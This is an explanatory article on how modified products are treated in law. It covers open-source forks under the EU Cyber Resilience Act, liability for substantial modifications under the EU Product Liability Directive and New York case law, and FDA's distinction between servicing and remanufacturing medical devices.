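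The Linux Foundation's project-hosting entities will act as stewards and file the reports for the projects they host, according to LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*. But most open-source projects have no steward, according to a working group's white paper covered in heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Unpaid developers who publish free code have no duties under the Act. People who contribute code to someone else's project have none either, even if they have permission to change its main copy, because responsibility depends on control over releases and distribution. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* says that publishing a security policy or answering reports of flaws creates no legal duties or liability for maintainers.

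Package repositories are public sites from which developers download ready-made code. A person who uploads free code to one without commercial intent is generally not placing it on the market. Under Recital 20 of the Act, merely hosting software on an open repository does not amount to supplying it. A repository's operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. The Act therefore doesn't require a repository to check each altered copy its users upload.

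### A fork, a product and a fault

Suppose volunteers publish a free library, a reusable piece of code, that reads image files. Another volunteer makes a fork, a copy she develops separately. She adds support for a new image format and uploads her fork to a package repository. The new format gives attackers another way to attack the software, so her change might well be substantial if the library were already on the market. But nobody has placed the library on the market, and she isn't supplying her fork commercially, so she is not a manufacturer. She can't be a steward either, because only organisations can.

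A company then builds her fork into a photo program and sells the program. Under the guidance, a firm that assembles components into a new product under its own name is integrating them, even if it adapts them first. The company is therefore the manufacturer of the whole program and can't limit its duties to the parts it wrote. It doesn't have to make the fork comply with the Act as a separate product, but the program must be secure with the fork in it. Before the sale, the company must do due diligence on the fork, in proportion to the risk. It might check for known flaws and find out whether the volunteer still releases security fixes.

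A year later, a researcher discovers that a specially prepared image can make the fork run an attacker's code. The company must protect its customers. It can use the volunteer's fix if she writes one, but she has no duty to. If she doesn't write one, the company has to write its own patch, replace the fork or remove the feature.

The company must also tell the volunteer about the flaw and share any fix it develops, since she maintains the component. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company doesn't have to report the flaw if it can confirm that she already knows, or if the fork no longer has a maintainer.

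According to SCHUTZWERK, the company must report a flaw to the authorities only if its own product contains the faulty code, an attacker can reach that code in the product, and someone is actually exploiting it there. If the photo program never opens files in the new format, an attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, in which case the company would not have to report it. If attackers are using the flaw against the program, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of this, a fuller notification within 72 hours of the same moment, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

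The maintainers of the original library have no obligations. If the fault was already in the code that the volunteer copied, the original library and every other fork of it may have the same flaw. But the company has to inform only the volunteer, who maintains the component it used, and the volunteer has no duty to pass the warning on. The Act applies to a fork mainly through the companies that sell products containing it. If no company sells such a product and the fork has no steward, nobody has a duty to repair the fork.

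The company could instead keep a private fork, which is its own altered copy of the library with unpublished changes, but it would then have to maintain that copy by itself. The summary of OpenSSF's podcast interview with Dave Russo of the software company Red Hat, *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026), puts the cost of private forks at $250,000 per release. It doesn't explain the calculation, and the cost surely varies with the size of the fork. Still, a manufacturer that has to fix the flaw anyway has good reason to contribute its changes to the public version, where others can help maintain them.

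### Objections in the consultation

Before the Act took effect, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in its 2024 position paper, *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act*, that accepting a licence without paying should not count as placing software on the market. The Commission has largely accepted this for open-source software, but a business that gives away a closed-source app can still be its manufacturer.

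The public consultation on the draft guidance ran from 3 March to 13 April 2026. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a policy group that took part, feared that a security update to an older product would bring the entire product under the Act, and that each minor update would restart the five-year support period. Under the final text, only the modified part of an older product must comply. Even a substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period, although the manufacturer must reassess how long support should last.

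The Coalition also thought the definition of open-source software was too narrow, and worried that companies would have to send fixes to maintainers in a prescribed format. The Commission clarified that common ways of sharing code can meet the definition, and it now lets companies use a project's existing channels for reporting flaws.

It did not accept the Coalition's request that organisations giving only incidental support to open-source projects should not count as stewards. A company that lends a project an engineer for a few weeks may therefore be unsure whether it is a steward. The Coalition still wants clearer rules on reusing documents across similar products, and on cloud services that fall under both the Act and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. The Coalition's list covers only its own requests, so it doesn't show whether objections from volunteers or small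 firms were addressed.

Many of the people affected may not know about these rules. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, June 2026) reported OpenSSF's finding that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act or unready for it. That figure overstates the compliance problem, because some of them are volunteers with no duties under the Act. Ignorance among companies matters more, because they have to fix and report flaws in the open-source code they sell. According to OpenSSF's podcast summary, three-quarters of North American technology companies did not know about the Act.

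## Who pays when a modified product injures someone

Product liability law determines who compensates a person injured by a modified product, and the EU is replacing its law this month. The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on 9 December covered by neither the old law nor the new one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a correction changed the date.

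Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

### When the modifier counts as the manufacturer

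Under Article 8(2), a person becomes the manufacturer of a product if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it on the market or put it into service.

Article 4(18) takes the meaning of "substantial" from product-safety law wherever that law sets a threshold. For machines, this will be the narrow test in the machinery regulation. If safety law sets no threshold, the directive requires both an unforeseen change in the product's performance, purpose or type and a new, different or greater danger, which is much the same as the first two conditions in the Blue Guide.

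Using the same threshold lets firms apply one test instead of two, but it also carries the gaps in safety law into liability law. A factory that alters a machine and makes it dangerously loud may not count as its manufacturer under the machinery regulation. In that case it isn't the manufacturer under the liability directive either, even if a worker loses his hearing. For six weeks, until 20 January 2027, the liability directive will also overlap with the old Machinery Directive, which sets no threshold. During that period the liability directive's broader test seems to govern machines unless national law has its own test.

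It is less clear whether Article 8(2) covers a factory that alters a press and keeps it. The factory doesn't sell the press, so it would have to "put it into service", which the directive defines as the first commercial use of a product that nobody has placed on the market before. The factory's use meets that definition if the alteration makes the press a new product, but not if it is legally still the press that its original manufacturer placed on the market years ago. Article 17 gives some support to treating it as a new product. Claims normally expire ten years after a product's first supply or use, but for a substantially modified product the ten years run from its supply or use after the modification.

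### Consent and control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. Article 11(2)(d) removes this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes changes the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it "authorises or consents to".

Suppose a workshop asks a press manufacturer for permission to fit a faster drive, and the manufacturer agrees. The new drive is too fast for the brake, and the press injures a worker. Because the manufacturer agreed to the change, it can't argue that the press was safe on delivery. The agreement also means that the workshop did not act outside the manufacturer's control, so Article 8(2) does not make it the manufacturer of the press. The workshop may still be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component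 if it built the drive, or under national negligence rules.

Consent is therefore expensive for the manufacturer, so a cautious one will refuse it in writing. The directive doesn't define consent, and leaves open whether a manufacturer consents by staying silent about a change it knows of. For published software and AI models, an important question is whether an open licence to modify the product counts as consent.

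Under the second part of the definition, a manufacturer also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else. This makes sense for updates, because the manufacturer of a connected machine can be liable for failing to supply one that the machine needs to stay safe. Read literally, however, the second part would put every later change to a connected product within the manufacturer's control, and Article 8(2) would never apply to the people who modify such products. A court is more likely to confine the second part to updates and, when somebody else makes the change, to ask whether the manufacturer consented.

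### Dividing the bill

A modifier that does count as the manufacturer can still avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If the workshop fitted its drive without permission and a flaw in the original frame then injured someone, the workshop could use this defence, but it would have to show that the extra speed had not put more stress on the frame.

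Sometimes both firms are liable, for example because the brake was weak from the start and the drive made matters worse. Under Article 12, the injured person can then claim the whole sum from either. If damages come to €300,000 and the workshop is bankrupt, the original manufacturer pays all €300,000. It can try to recover a share from the workshop afterwards, but bears the risk that nothing is left. Neither contract terms nor a third party's fault can reduce what either firm owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can.

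Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds the volunteer's fork of an image library into its photo program, and a bug in the fork destroys a customer's family photographs, the volunteer owes nothing under the directive. The company is liable because a manufacturer's liability extends to the components it builds in. The directive gives the company no claim against the volunteer.

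### National laws are late

A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so each member state has to write these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that about a third of the member states had published draft bills by June. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found slow progress in many countries.

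In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. That may not be enough for a claim against a modifier, because the 1985 directive had no counterpart to Article 8(2). States that legislate on time can't make the modifier rule stricter or more lenient, but they have some freedom over the defence that protects manufacturers from liability for defects nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

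### A hole in the safety gate

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. Several leading cases on modified machines come from New York and concern injured workers. Workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays regardless of fault, generally prevents these workers from suing their employer, so they sue the machine's manufacturer. The manufacturer then tries to make the employer contribute to the damages.

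Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic-moulding machine crushed his hand in October 1971. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the manufacturer had fitted the machine with a sliding safety gate that had a clear plastic window, and the machine ran only with the gate closed. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which could not pass through a closed gate, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. The switches still detected a closed gate, so the machine kept running when Robinson's hand went through the hole.

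Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, knew about the practice. Shortly before the sale, its representatives visited the plant and saw two identical machines with holes in their gates. Plastic Jewel's manager asked for a gate that would suit the work. Reed-Prentice refused to change its design and complained in a letter that the customer had defeated the machine's safety features. At trial, Robinson's expert described two changes to the gate that would have allowed the bead work without making the machine unreasonably dangerous. The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel.

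The court overturned the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or in strict liability (which needs no proof of fault), if someone substantially alters the product after the sale and the alteration is the direct legal cause of the injury. The manufacturer must supply a product that is safe when it leaves its hands, but does not have to design one that nobody can abuse. The court accepted that an employer's misuse might be foreseeable, but it would not hold the manufacturer liable for the employer's deliberate choice, because it feared that manufacturers would then be liable for every injury involving their products.

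The court narrowed this rule six years later in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, which the Second Circuit summarised in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998). A roll of paper fell on a forklift driver whose truck's overhead guard had been removed. The guard was easy to remove, and the truck was more useful without it. The manufacturer could be liable if it had purposely built the truck to work without the guard, because removing the guard would then be part of the design.

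### The warning on the meat grinder

Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993, after a week in the job. Hobart had sold the grinder in about 1961 with a guard over the opening but no warning against using it without one. After learning that many customers were removing the guards, Hobart began putting warnings on new machines in 1962. Three rivets held the guard on Liriano's grinder, according to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. It had stayed in place for more than 30 years, until the supermarket forced it off a few weeks before the accident.

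The trial judge dismissed the claim that the design was defective but let the jury consider the missing warning. The jury put 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket, and Liriano himself was found one-third at fault in a second trial. If the companies split the remaining two-thirds in the same proportion, Hobart pays about $3,300 of every $100,000 of loss and the supermarket pays about $63,300.

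The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, asked New York's highest court whether the defence in Robinson's case also ruled out claims about warnings. The state court answered in 1998 that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when the alteration defeats a claim about the design. A warning costs much less than a redesign, and a manufacturer can often add one after learning how customers use its machines.

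Hobart still argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. In its final ruling, *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A "steep road" sign is of little use to a driver who can see the hill, but a sign for a flatter route may lead the driver to take it. Similarly, a new worker might know that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that it was supposed to have a guard. The court also presumed that the missing warning had contributed to the accident and required Hobart to prove otherwise.

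Bowbeer and Killoran attack that presumption. They note that Liriano could not read English, and that an earlier label telling users to keep their fingers out of the machine had already disappeared. They expect the ruling to produce more labels about obvious dangers without improving safety much. Bowbeer was a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Liriano's inability to read English is a strong objection in this case, but a picture of the missing guard would partly overcome it.

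Later courts have limited the duty to warn. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), the New York Appellate Division refused to extend it to different facts, stressing that Hobart had known customers were routinely removing the guards. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which a butcher's apprentice lost an arm after colleagues removed a grinder's guard to work faster. The court rejected his failure-to-warn claim because it thought common sense should have alerted him to the danger. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about safer alternatives, and it leaves manufacturers unsure when they need a warning.

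### Rebuilt and resold machines

Neither of these cases involved a business that rebuilt a machine and sold it again. For such sales, American courts can consult section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds a court only if the court adopts it. The Connecticut Superior Court's *Stanton v. Carlson Sales, Inc* (1998) lists four situations in which a business that sells a defective used product is liable:

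- the defect results from the seller's lack of reasonable care
- the seller's marketing leads buyers to expect a product no riskier than a new one
- the seller, or an earlier business in the chain of sale, remanufactured the product
- the product breaks a safety law that applies to it

Remanufacturing here means rebuilding used goods for resale, a broader meaning than in medical-device law. A dealer can be liable for a press that an earlier seller remanufactured, even if the dealer did none of the work. The EU directive protects such a dealer better, because a distributor is liable in place of the manufacturer only if it fails, within a month of the victim's request, to name its supplier or a responsible firm in the EU.

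Mark Stanton lost three fingers in a punch press that was more than 20 years old. The seller, Carlson, had sold it "as is" without repairing or modifying it. The court let Stanton's claim go ahead because Connecticut holds sellers of used and new goods to the same strict standard. It was wary of section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which makes many claims depend on the seller's fault. It thought an "as is" label might be fair to a buyer who accepts the risk, but not to an employee who had no part in the purchase.

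### One missing guard under two systems

Suppose a factory in the EU buys a moulding machine in 2028. A year later, a supervisor removes the guard to save a few seconds per cycle, and the machine crushes a worker's hand. The guard was well designed, and the manufacturer did not know that it had been removed.

The manufacturer pays nothing under the directive if it proves that the machine was probably safe on delivery. The employer may not count as the new manufacturer, because the machinery regulation's test requires a danger that calls for new protective measures, and here putting the old guard back would be enough. The test suits upgrades better than removing a safety device. If a court nevertheless found the modification substantial and treated the machine as newly put into service, the employer would be liable as its manufacturer. The worker would then have little trouble proving a defect,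 because the directive presumes one if a product lacks a safety feature that the law requires to prevent that kind of injury. Otherwise the worker has to rely on national accident insurance or a negligence claim, which the directive leaves untouched.

In New York, the manufacturer would also pay nothing, because the guard's removal would defeat the claim about the design. Workers' compensation would pay. So in both systems the cost normally falls on the employer or its insurer. The result can change with small differences in the facts:

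| What happened | Who can be liable under the EU directive | Who can be liable in New York |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that customers removed the guard and gave no warning | The manufacturer, if the design or instructions were defective in view of that foreseeable use | The manufacturer, for failing to warn |
| The manufacturer agreed to the removal after the sale | The manufacturer, if the removal was a substantial modification | Unsettled |
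| The guard was badly designed | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| A dealer removed the guard and resold the machine | The dealer, if the removal was a substantial modification | The dealer, at least if it was careless |

A product's age can also determine whether its manufacturer pays. Liriano's grinder was over 30 years old, so under the EU's ten-year limit his claim against Hobart would have expired long before the accident, unless removing the guard had started a new period.

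### Should manufacturers pay for changes they can foresee?

New York has long held that a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design when someone else's substantial alteration of the product causes the injury, even if the alteration was foreseeable. Courts in other states have disagreed. In *Fahey v. Rockwell Graphic Systems* (1985), a Massachusetts appeals court made liability depend on what was reasonably foreseeable. In *Brown v. U.S. Stove Co.* (1984), New Jersey's Supreme Court criticised decisions that protect the manufacturer no matter how foreseeable the alteration was.

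The argument for holding the manufacturer liable is that it can often prevent the injury most easily. Reed-Prentice could have designed one gate for bead work, whereas each new employee at Plastic Jewel had to keep clear of the hole on every cycle. A manufacturer that doesn't have to pay for injuries from foreseeable alterations also has less reason to ask why customers make them. The argument against liability is that the employer chose to cut the hole and profited from it. If the manufacturer pays for that choice, the employer has less reason to leave the gate intact, and careful customers pay higher prices to cover injuries caused by careless ones.

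The New York Court of Appeals revisited the question in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A farmer had bought a tractor-driven machine for digging post holes, with a plastic shield over its rotating shaft. The shield kept hitting the ground and broke after a few years. He threw it away and did not replace it, though a new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. He later lent the machine to a neighbour, and 16-year-old Jessica Bowers lost an arm while her stepfather was operating it. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 67% of the liability on the companies that made and sold the machine, 30% on the farmer and 3% on the stepfather.

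The court upheld the verdict. The manufacturer's defence applies only to a product that was safe to begin with, and the jury could find that a shield that broke in ordinary use was defective from the start. The companies had never tested the shield against the ground, although one of their engineers knew it sometimes touched the ground. The dissenting judge, Robert Smith, objected that a plaintiff who alleges a bad design always says the product was unsafe from the start, so the defence would protect only manufacturers who didn't need it. He also suspected that the jury had looked for a defendant who could afford to pay. Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly wrote in *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense* (2014) that the ruling brought New York closer to other states.

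The case for making the manufacturer pay is strong if a machine can't do its ordinary work with its guard on, because the removal is then largely a result of the design. The case is weaker if the guard only slows the work down. In the 2024 grinder case, the apprentice's expert called the removal foreseeable but had not checked whether the grinder could reach its advertised speed with the guard in place. That test would have been better evidence than a general opinion about how butchers behave.

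The EU directive considers both consent and foreseeability. Another person's modification falls within the manufacturer's control only if the manufacturer consents to it; knowing about it is not enough. But a court deciding whether the product was defective in the first place must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". In Europe, Reed-Prentice's letter would therefore have helped the company by proving that it had refused consent, but also hurt it by proving that it knew exactly how its customer was using the machine.

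## Repair versus remanufacturing of medical devices in the United States

The New York cases determine who pays after an injury. For medical devices, US federal law also specifies in advance which alterations make a repairer a manufacturer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. Servicing is repair or maintenance that returns a device to its original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications and to its original intended use. Remanufacturing significantly changes those specifications or that use. Performance specifications include a pump's accuracy or a laser's energy output, and safety specifications include alarms, sensors and locks.

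A firm that only services devices has very few duties to FDA. A remanufacturer generally has the same duties as the company that designed the device, and there is no lighter set of duties in between.

### The definition since February 2026

FDA first defined a remanufacturer in its 1996 quality-system rules. On 2 February 2026 it replaced most of those rules with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers, but it kept the definition and changed only its paragraph number, from section 820.3(w) to section 820.3(a). eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text of the new rules, defines a remanufacturer as anyone whose work on a finished device, whether restoring, repackaging or "any other act", significantly changes its performance specifications, safety specifications or intended use. FDA's *Remanufacturing and Servicing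 Medical Devices*, a web page updated on 2 February 2026, cites the new section number.

Whether work counts as remanufacturing depends less on the kind of work than on whether it "significantly" changes the device's performance or safety specifications or its intended use. A workshop that restores a worn scanner to its original state has not changed the specifications, so it is not a remanufacturer. The definition applies to "any person" and has no own-use exemption, so on its wording a hospital that alters its own equipment can be a remanufacturer even if it never sells that equipment.

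FDA believes it could regulate servicing too, but it has mostly chosen not to. According to FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018), the agency told firms in 1987 that anyone who rebuilt used devices for resale had to register and follow the manufacturing rules. In 1996 it left independent servicers and refurbishers out of the quality-system rules, even though it thought they met the definition of a manufacturer, because it wanted to address "competitive and other issues" in a separate rule. It withdrew the 1987 policy in 1998, and by 2018 it had not written the separate rule. AgencyIQ's *FDA holds the line on remanufacturing definitions in newly finalized guidance* describes the current approach as enforcement discretion, meaning that FDA declines to enforce the quality-system rules against servicing.

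### What a remanufacturer has to do

FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), a non-binding guidance document issued on 10 May 2024, sets out the duties. Unless a specific exemption applies, a remanufacturer must:

- register its premises with FDA every year and list its devices, separately from the original manufacturer's listing
- run a quality system that covers design, purchasing, production and records
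- report deaths and serious injuries that its devices may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again
- report repairs or withdrawals that it carries out to reduce a risk to health
- relabel the device with its own details, a new identification number, and any new instructions and warnings

A firm that remanufactures a device may also need FDA's permission before it starts the work, depending on the device's risk class. Most devices in class I, the lowest, need no permission. Most in class II need a premarket notification (510(k)) showing that the altered device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the firm must submit scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. These rules are stricter than the EU's machinery regulation, under which most modifiers assess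 their own work.

FDA decides which rules apply based on what a firm does to a particular device, whatever the firm calls itself. A workshop is a servicer when it replaces a cooling pump with an equivalent one, but the same workshop is probably a remanufacturer when it fits a faster motor to a powered wheelchair.

RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the final guidance added a section on duties, which clarifies that FDA can investigate and inspect remanufacturers. But servicers don't have to register, so a firm that wrongly believes it is only a servicer won't appear on FDA's register.

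### The 2024 guidance step by step

The guidance covers reusable devices of every risk class, but not single-use devices that someone cleans and reuses, which have their own rules. A firm first checks whether its work changes the device's intended use. Making a single-use device reusable, or changing where on the body a device is used, is likely to be remanufacturing.

The firm then checks whether it is changing the device's sterilisation method, instructions for cleaning between patients, control mechanism, operating principle or energy type. FDA considers these changes so likely to be remanufacturing that it does not recommend further analysis. In a webinar transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2024), a participant asked about replacing dry-cell batteries with a rechargeable lithium battery. Frances Wilder, an FDA adviser, answered that this sounded like a change of energy type and was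 therefore likely to be remanufacturing.

For other changes to physical parts, the guidance has a flowchart with three questions:

1. Does the work add, remove or change anything that touches body tissue, either directly or through a fluid or gas?
2. Does it add, remove or replace any part, or change a part's dimensions or performance?
3. Does it create or alter a risk, or change the device's performance or safety specifications?

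A firm that is unsure should answer yes. A yes means only that the firm must find out whether the work significantly changes the device's specifications, since even replacing a part with an identical one counts as a yes to the second question. If the work does change them significantly, it is likely to be remanufacturing; otherwise, the firm moves on to the next question.

A change is significant if it takes the device outside the original manufacturer's specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. The firm determines this by testing the device, assessing the risk, or both. FDA recommends a method consistent with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. Removing or bypassing a fuse, an alarm or another safety feature is likely to be significant.

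The firm must also consider all its changes together, because several small ones may add up to a significant one. It must always compare the device with the version the manufacturer lawfully sold. If it could instead compare the device with its condition after the previous repair, a series of repairs could take the device far from its specifications without any single repair counting as remanufacturing.

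FDA recommends keeping a signed record of the decision on whether work is remanufacturing. The record should give the device, the dates, the work, the parts and the reasons, clearly enough for an FDA investigator to follow. FDA provides two samples. One explains in a few sentences why replacing a syringe pump's door with an identical part is not remanufacturing. The other covers an endoscope with a new lens, irrigation channel and outer shaft. It assesses each change, then all three together, and cites eight supporting documents. A firm that repeats an identical job on the same model can refer to its earlier record.

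FDA does not recommend the flowchart for original manufacturers working on their own devices, or for firms that restore devices to specification with the manufacturer's authorisation. Original manufacturers must assess the work through their own quality systems and remain responsible for it even if they hire someone else to do it.

### A lens, a drill and a pump

An endoscope is a tube with a camera or lens for looking inside the body. In one of FDA's examples, a repairer replaces an endoscope's cracked lens with one from another supplier, using the original manufacturer's glue. Tests show that the new lens has the same material and optical specifications, that the image is as good as before and that the original cleaning instructions still work. This is not remanufacturing, even though the lens came from another supplier.

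In the second version, the new lens comes from a newer endoscope by the same manufacturer. FDA has already cleared that model, which has higher resolution and less distortion. Fitting its lens to the older endoscope is still remanufacturing, because the older endoscope now performs differently from the device the manufacturer lawfully sold.

FDA counts improvements as changes, whereas under EU machinery law an unforeseen change is substantial only if it adds a hazard or increases a risk. One argument for FDA's approach is that doctors rely on the performance stated in the instructions, so an unexpected difference may mislead them even if it is an improvement on paper. The drawback is that a repairer who can obtain only a lens better than the original may need FDA's permission to use it.

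FDA's example of wear over time is a steel hand drill that surgeons use to make holes for orthopaedic implants. A hole of the wrong size can leave the implant loose. Sharpening the drill for the first time is not remanufacturing if the drill keeps its labelled diameter and edge angle and still makes a hole of the right size. In a second version, the drill has a titanium nitride coating and has been sharpened several times. Its diameter has hardly changed, but the coating on the cutting surface is no longer intact and the drill cuts badly, so the latest sharpening is remanufacturing. Because the two drills differ in coating as well as in number of sharpenings, the example does not show how often a repairer could sharpen an uncoated drill.

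A device can also pass a test of its main function and still have changed significantly. An infusion pump pushes medicine through a flexible tube by squeezing it with rollers. In another of FDA's examples, a repairer replaces the pump's rotor with one whose rollers are the same size but made of steel instead of plastic. The pump still delivers the right amount, but FDA considers this remanufacturing because steel wears the tube out faster, so a patient may receive too little medicine before the tube is due for replacement.

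At the webinar, an independent servicer argued that a repair with non-original parts should not count as a significant change if he tested the device with calibrated equipment according to the manufacturer's instructions. Wilder told him to also compare the specifications of the original and replacement parts and record any differences. Testing the pump's flow rate on the day of the repair, for example, would not have revealed the problem.

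### Why software gets separate treatment

FDA gives two reasons why the flowchart does not apply to software. Software changes often affect a program's overall structure, its requirements or its known but uncorrected faults, and traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of a software failure. Engineers can test a few hundred motors and estimate how many will fail within a year, but a programming error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. There is therefore little basis for a risk assessment that needs a probability.

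FDA lists 13 software activities that are likely not remanufacturing. They include running diagnostics, checking for viruses, backing up data, managing user accounts, reinstalling the original software and restoring a previous configuration. Most other software changes are likely to be remanufacturing. FDA's Katelyn Bittleman said at a webinar that the agency listed these activities because a list of the others would have been much longer.

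FDA applies this approach in three examples:

| Software change | FDA's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Installing a patch authorised by the manufacturer on a microscope for examining the cornea | Not remanufacturing, because the patch maintains the original specifications |
| Letting a remote technician control a device, when previously the technician could only see its status | Remanufacturing, because the device could reset or move unexpectedly |
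| Adapting a device's software to run on Linux instead of Windows | Remanufacturing, because it amounts to a redesign and brings new risks |

The manufacturer's consent matters much more for software than for physical parts. A lens from another supplier can be acceptable if its specifications match, but the list covers updates and security patches only if the manufacturer provides or authorises them. A hospital's own patch for a known security flaw in a device the manufacturer no longer supports is therefore not on the list and may well be remanufacturing. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the result would depend on whether the patch added risk or a new purpose, regardless of whether the original developer had approved it.

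A firm can still argue that an unlisted change is not significant, but it gets little help. FDA tells it to document its decision in line with the guidance's principle on risk assessment, but the same section excludes software from the flowchart's risk-assessment method. When a webinar participant asked how to judge unlisted changes without a flowchart, Bittleman suggested contacting FDA about specific cases.

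FDA's treatment of upgrades is also unclear. The list covers upgrades provided by the original manufacturer, and FDA's definition of refurbishing includes installing them. Yet when a participant in FDA's webinar asked about a manufacturer that installs its own cleared upgrade while refurbishing a used device, FDA's Angela Krueger thought this was likely to be remanufacturing, because the word "upgrade" suggests a significant change. The answer may make little practical difference to the manufacturer. Krueger told another participant that a manufacturer that had obtained the new 510(k) its changes needed had probably met its duties.

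### What FDA told Congress in 2018

In its 2018 report, FDA estimated that between 16,520 and 20,830 firms serviced medical devices. It found 4,791 in a commercial database of companies. It then compiled a separate sample of 130 known servicers, only 34 of which (26%) were in its database results. If the database missed the same share of all servicers, the total would be 4,791 ÷ 0.26, or about 18,400.

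That range looks too narrow. It corresponds to a database that captured between 23% and 29% of firms. For a random sample of 130, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 34%, which gives roughly 14,000 to 26,000 firms. Some of these firms also manufacture or remanufacture devices.

FDA and ECRI Institute, an independent health research organisation, then looked for evidence of harm:

| Evidence | What the search found |
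|---|---|
| Adverse-event reports to FDA, March 1992 to June 2017 | 4,301 mentioned a repair by a third party, including 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries |
| Complaints to FDA since 2009 | 68 were relevant: 28 concerned remanufacturing and 40 concerned servicing |
| ECRI's search of 2,114,303 adverse-event reports, 2006 to 2015 | 86 involved servicing, repair or maintenance problems |
| Research articles published since 2008 | 1 of 502 addressed the question, without enough detail to answer it |

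FDA could definitively link only three of the 40 deaths to servicing. Two engineers died while servicing scanners, and the third death followed the incorrect reinstallation of a rail for a patient lift. A fourth death was due to remanufacturing. The camera of a remanufactured imaging system that FDA had never cleared or approved fell on a patient. For the other 36 deaths, the reports did not contain enough information to establish whether the repair had contributed.

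FDA concluded that the evidence could not show whether servicing posed a widespread danger and did not justify new rules. It also said that most of the comments, complaints and adverse-event reports blaming poor servicing were actually about remanufacturing. FDA repeated this finding in its 2024 guidance, but the figures in the report don't establish it. Remanufacturing accounted for 28 of the 68 complaints (41%) and one of the four deaths with a clear cause. The report does not give a similar breakdown for the 4,301 adverse-event reports or the public comments. Elsewhere it uses the phrase "a significant portion", which fits the published numbers better.

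The data also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many repairs took place. ECRI's 86 cases are 0.004% of the reports it searched, not of all repairs. Most reports omit who last serviced the device, when, and with which parts. Hospitals and manufacturers may also not recognise that a repair caused a problem, or may not report it.

The reports may also be biased, because manufacturers submitted 4,240 of the 4,301 (nearly 99%), and many of them compete with independent firms for repair work. By contrast, more complaints alleged poor servicing by original manufacturers (29) than by independent firms (10). Neither the reports nor the complaints show who does better repairs, because nobody knows how many devices each group services.

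### Manufacturers against independent repairers

Both sides at FDA's 2016 workshop agreed that good servicing protects patients, but they disagreed about who should be regulated. Manufacturers argued that some independent firms used untrained staff and parts of unknown origin, and that incomplete service records made accidents hard to investigate. They wanted every servicer to follow at least part of the quality-system rules. The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which represents scanner makers, went further in *FDA Report on Medical Device Servicing Rightly Recognizes Need for Adoption* (2018), calling on Congress to require independent servicers to register and report adverse events.

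Independent repairers replied that nobody had shown a safety problem, and that new rules would raise costs and leave hospitals with fewer choices. They complained that manufacturers restricted access to manuals, parts, service software and training, or charged too much for them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, asked FDA not to burden competition without a matching benefit. ECRI's David Jamison estimated in 24x7's *ECRI Institute Research Underpins FDA Medical Device Servicing Report* that letting only original manufacturers service equipment could more than double the cost. That restriction would go much further than registration, so his estimate is not an argument against the manufacturers' milder proposals.

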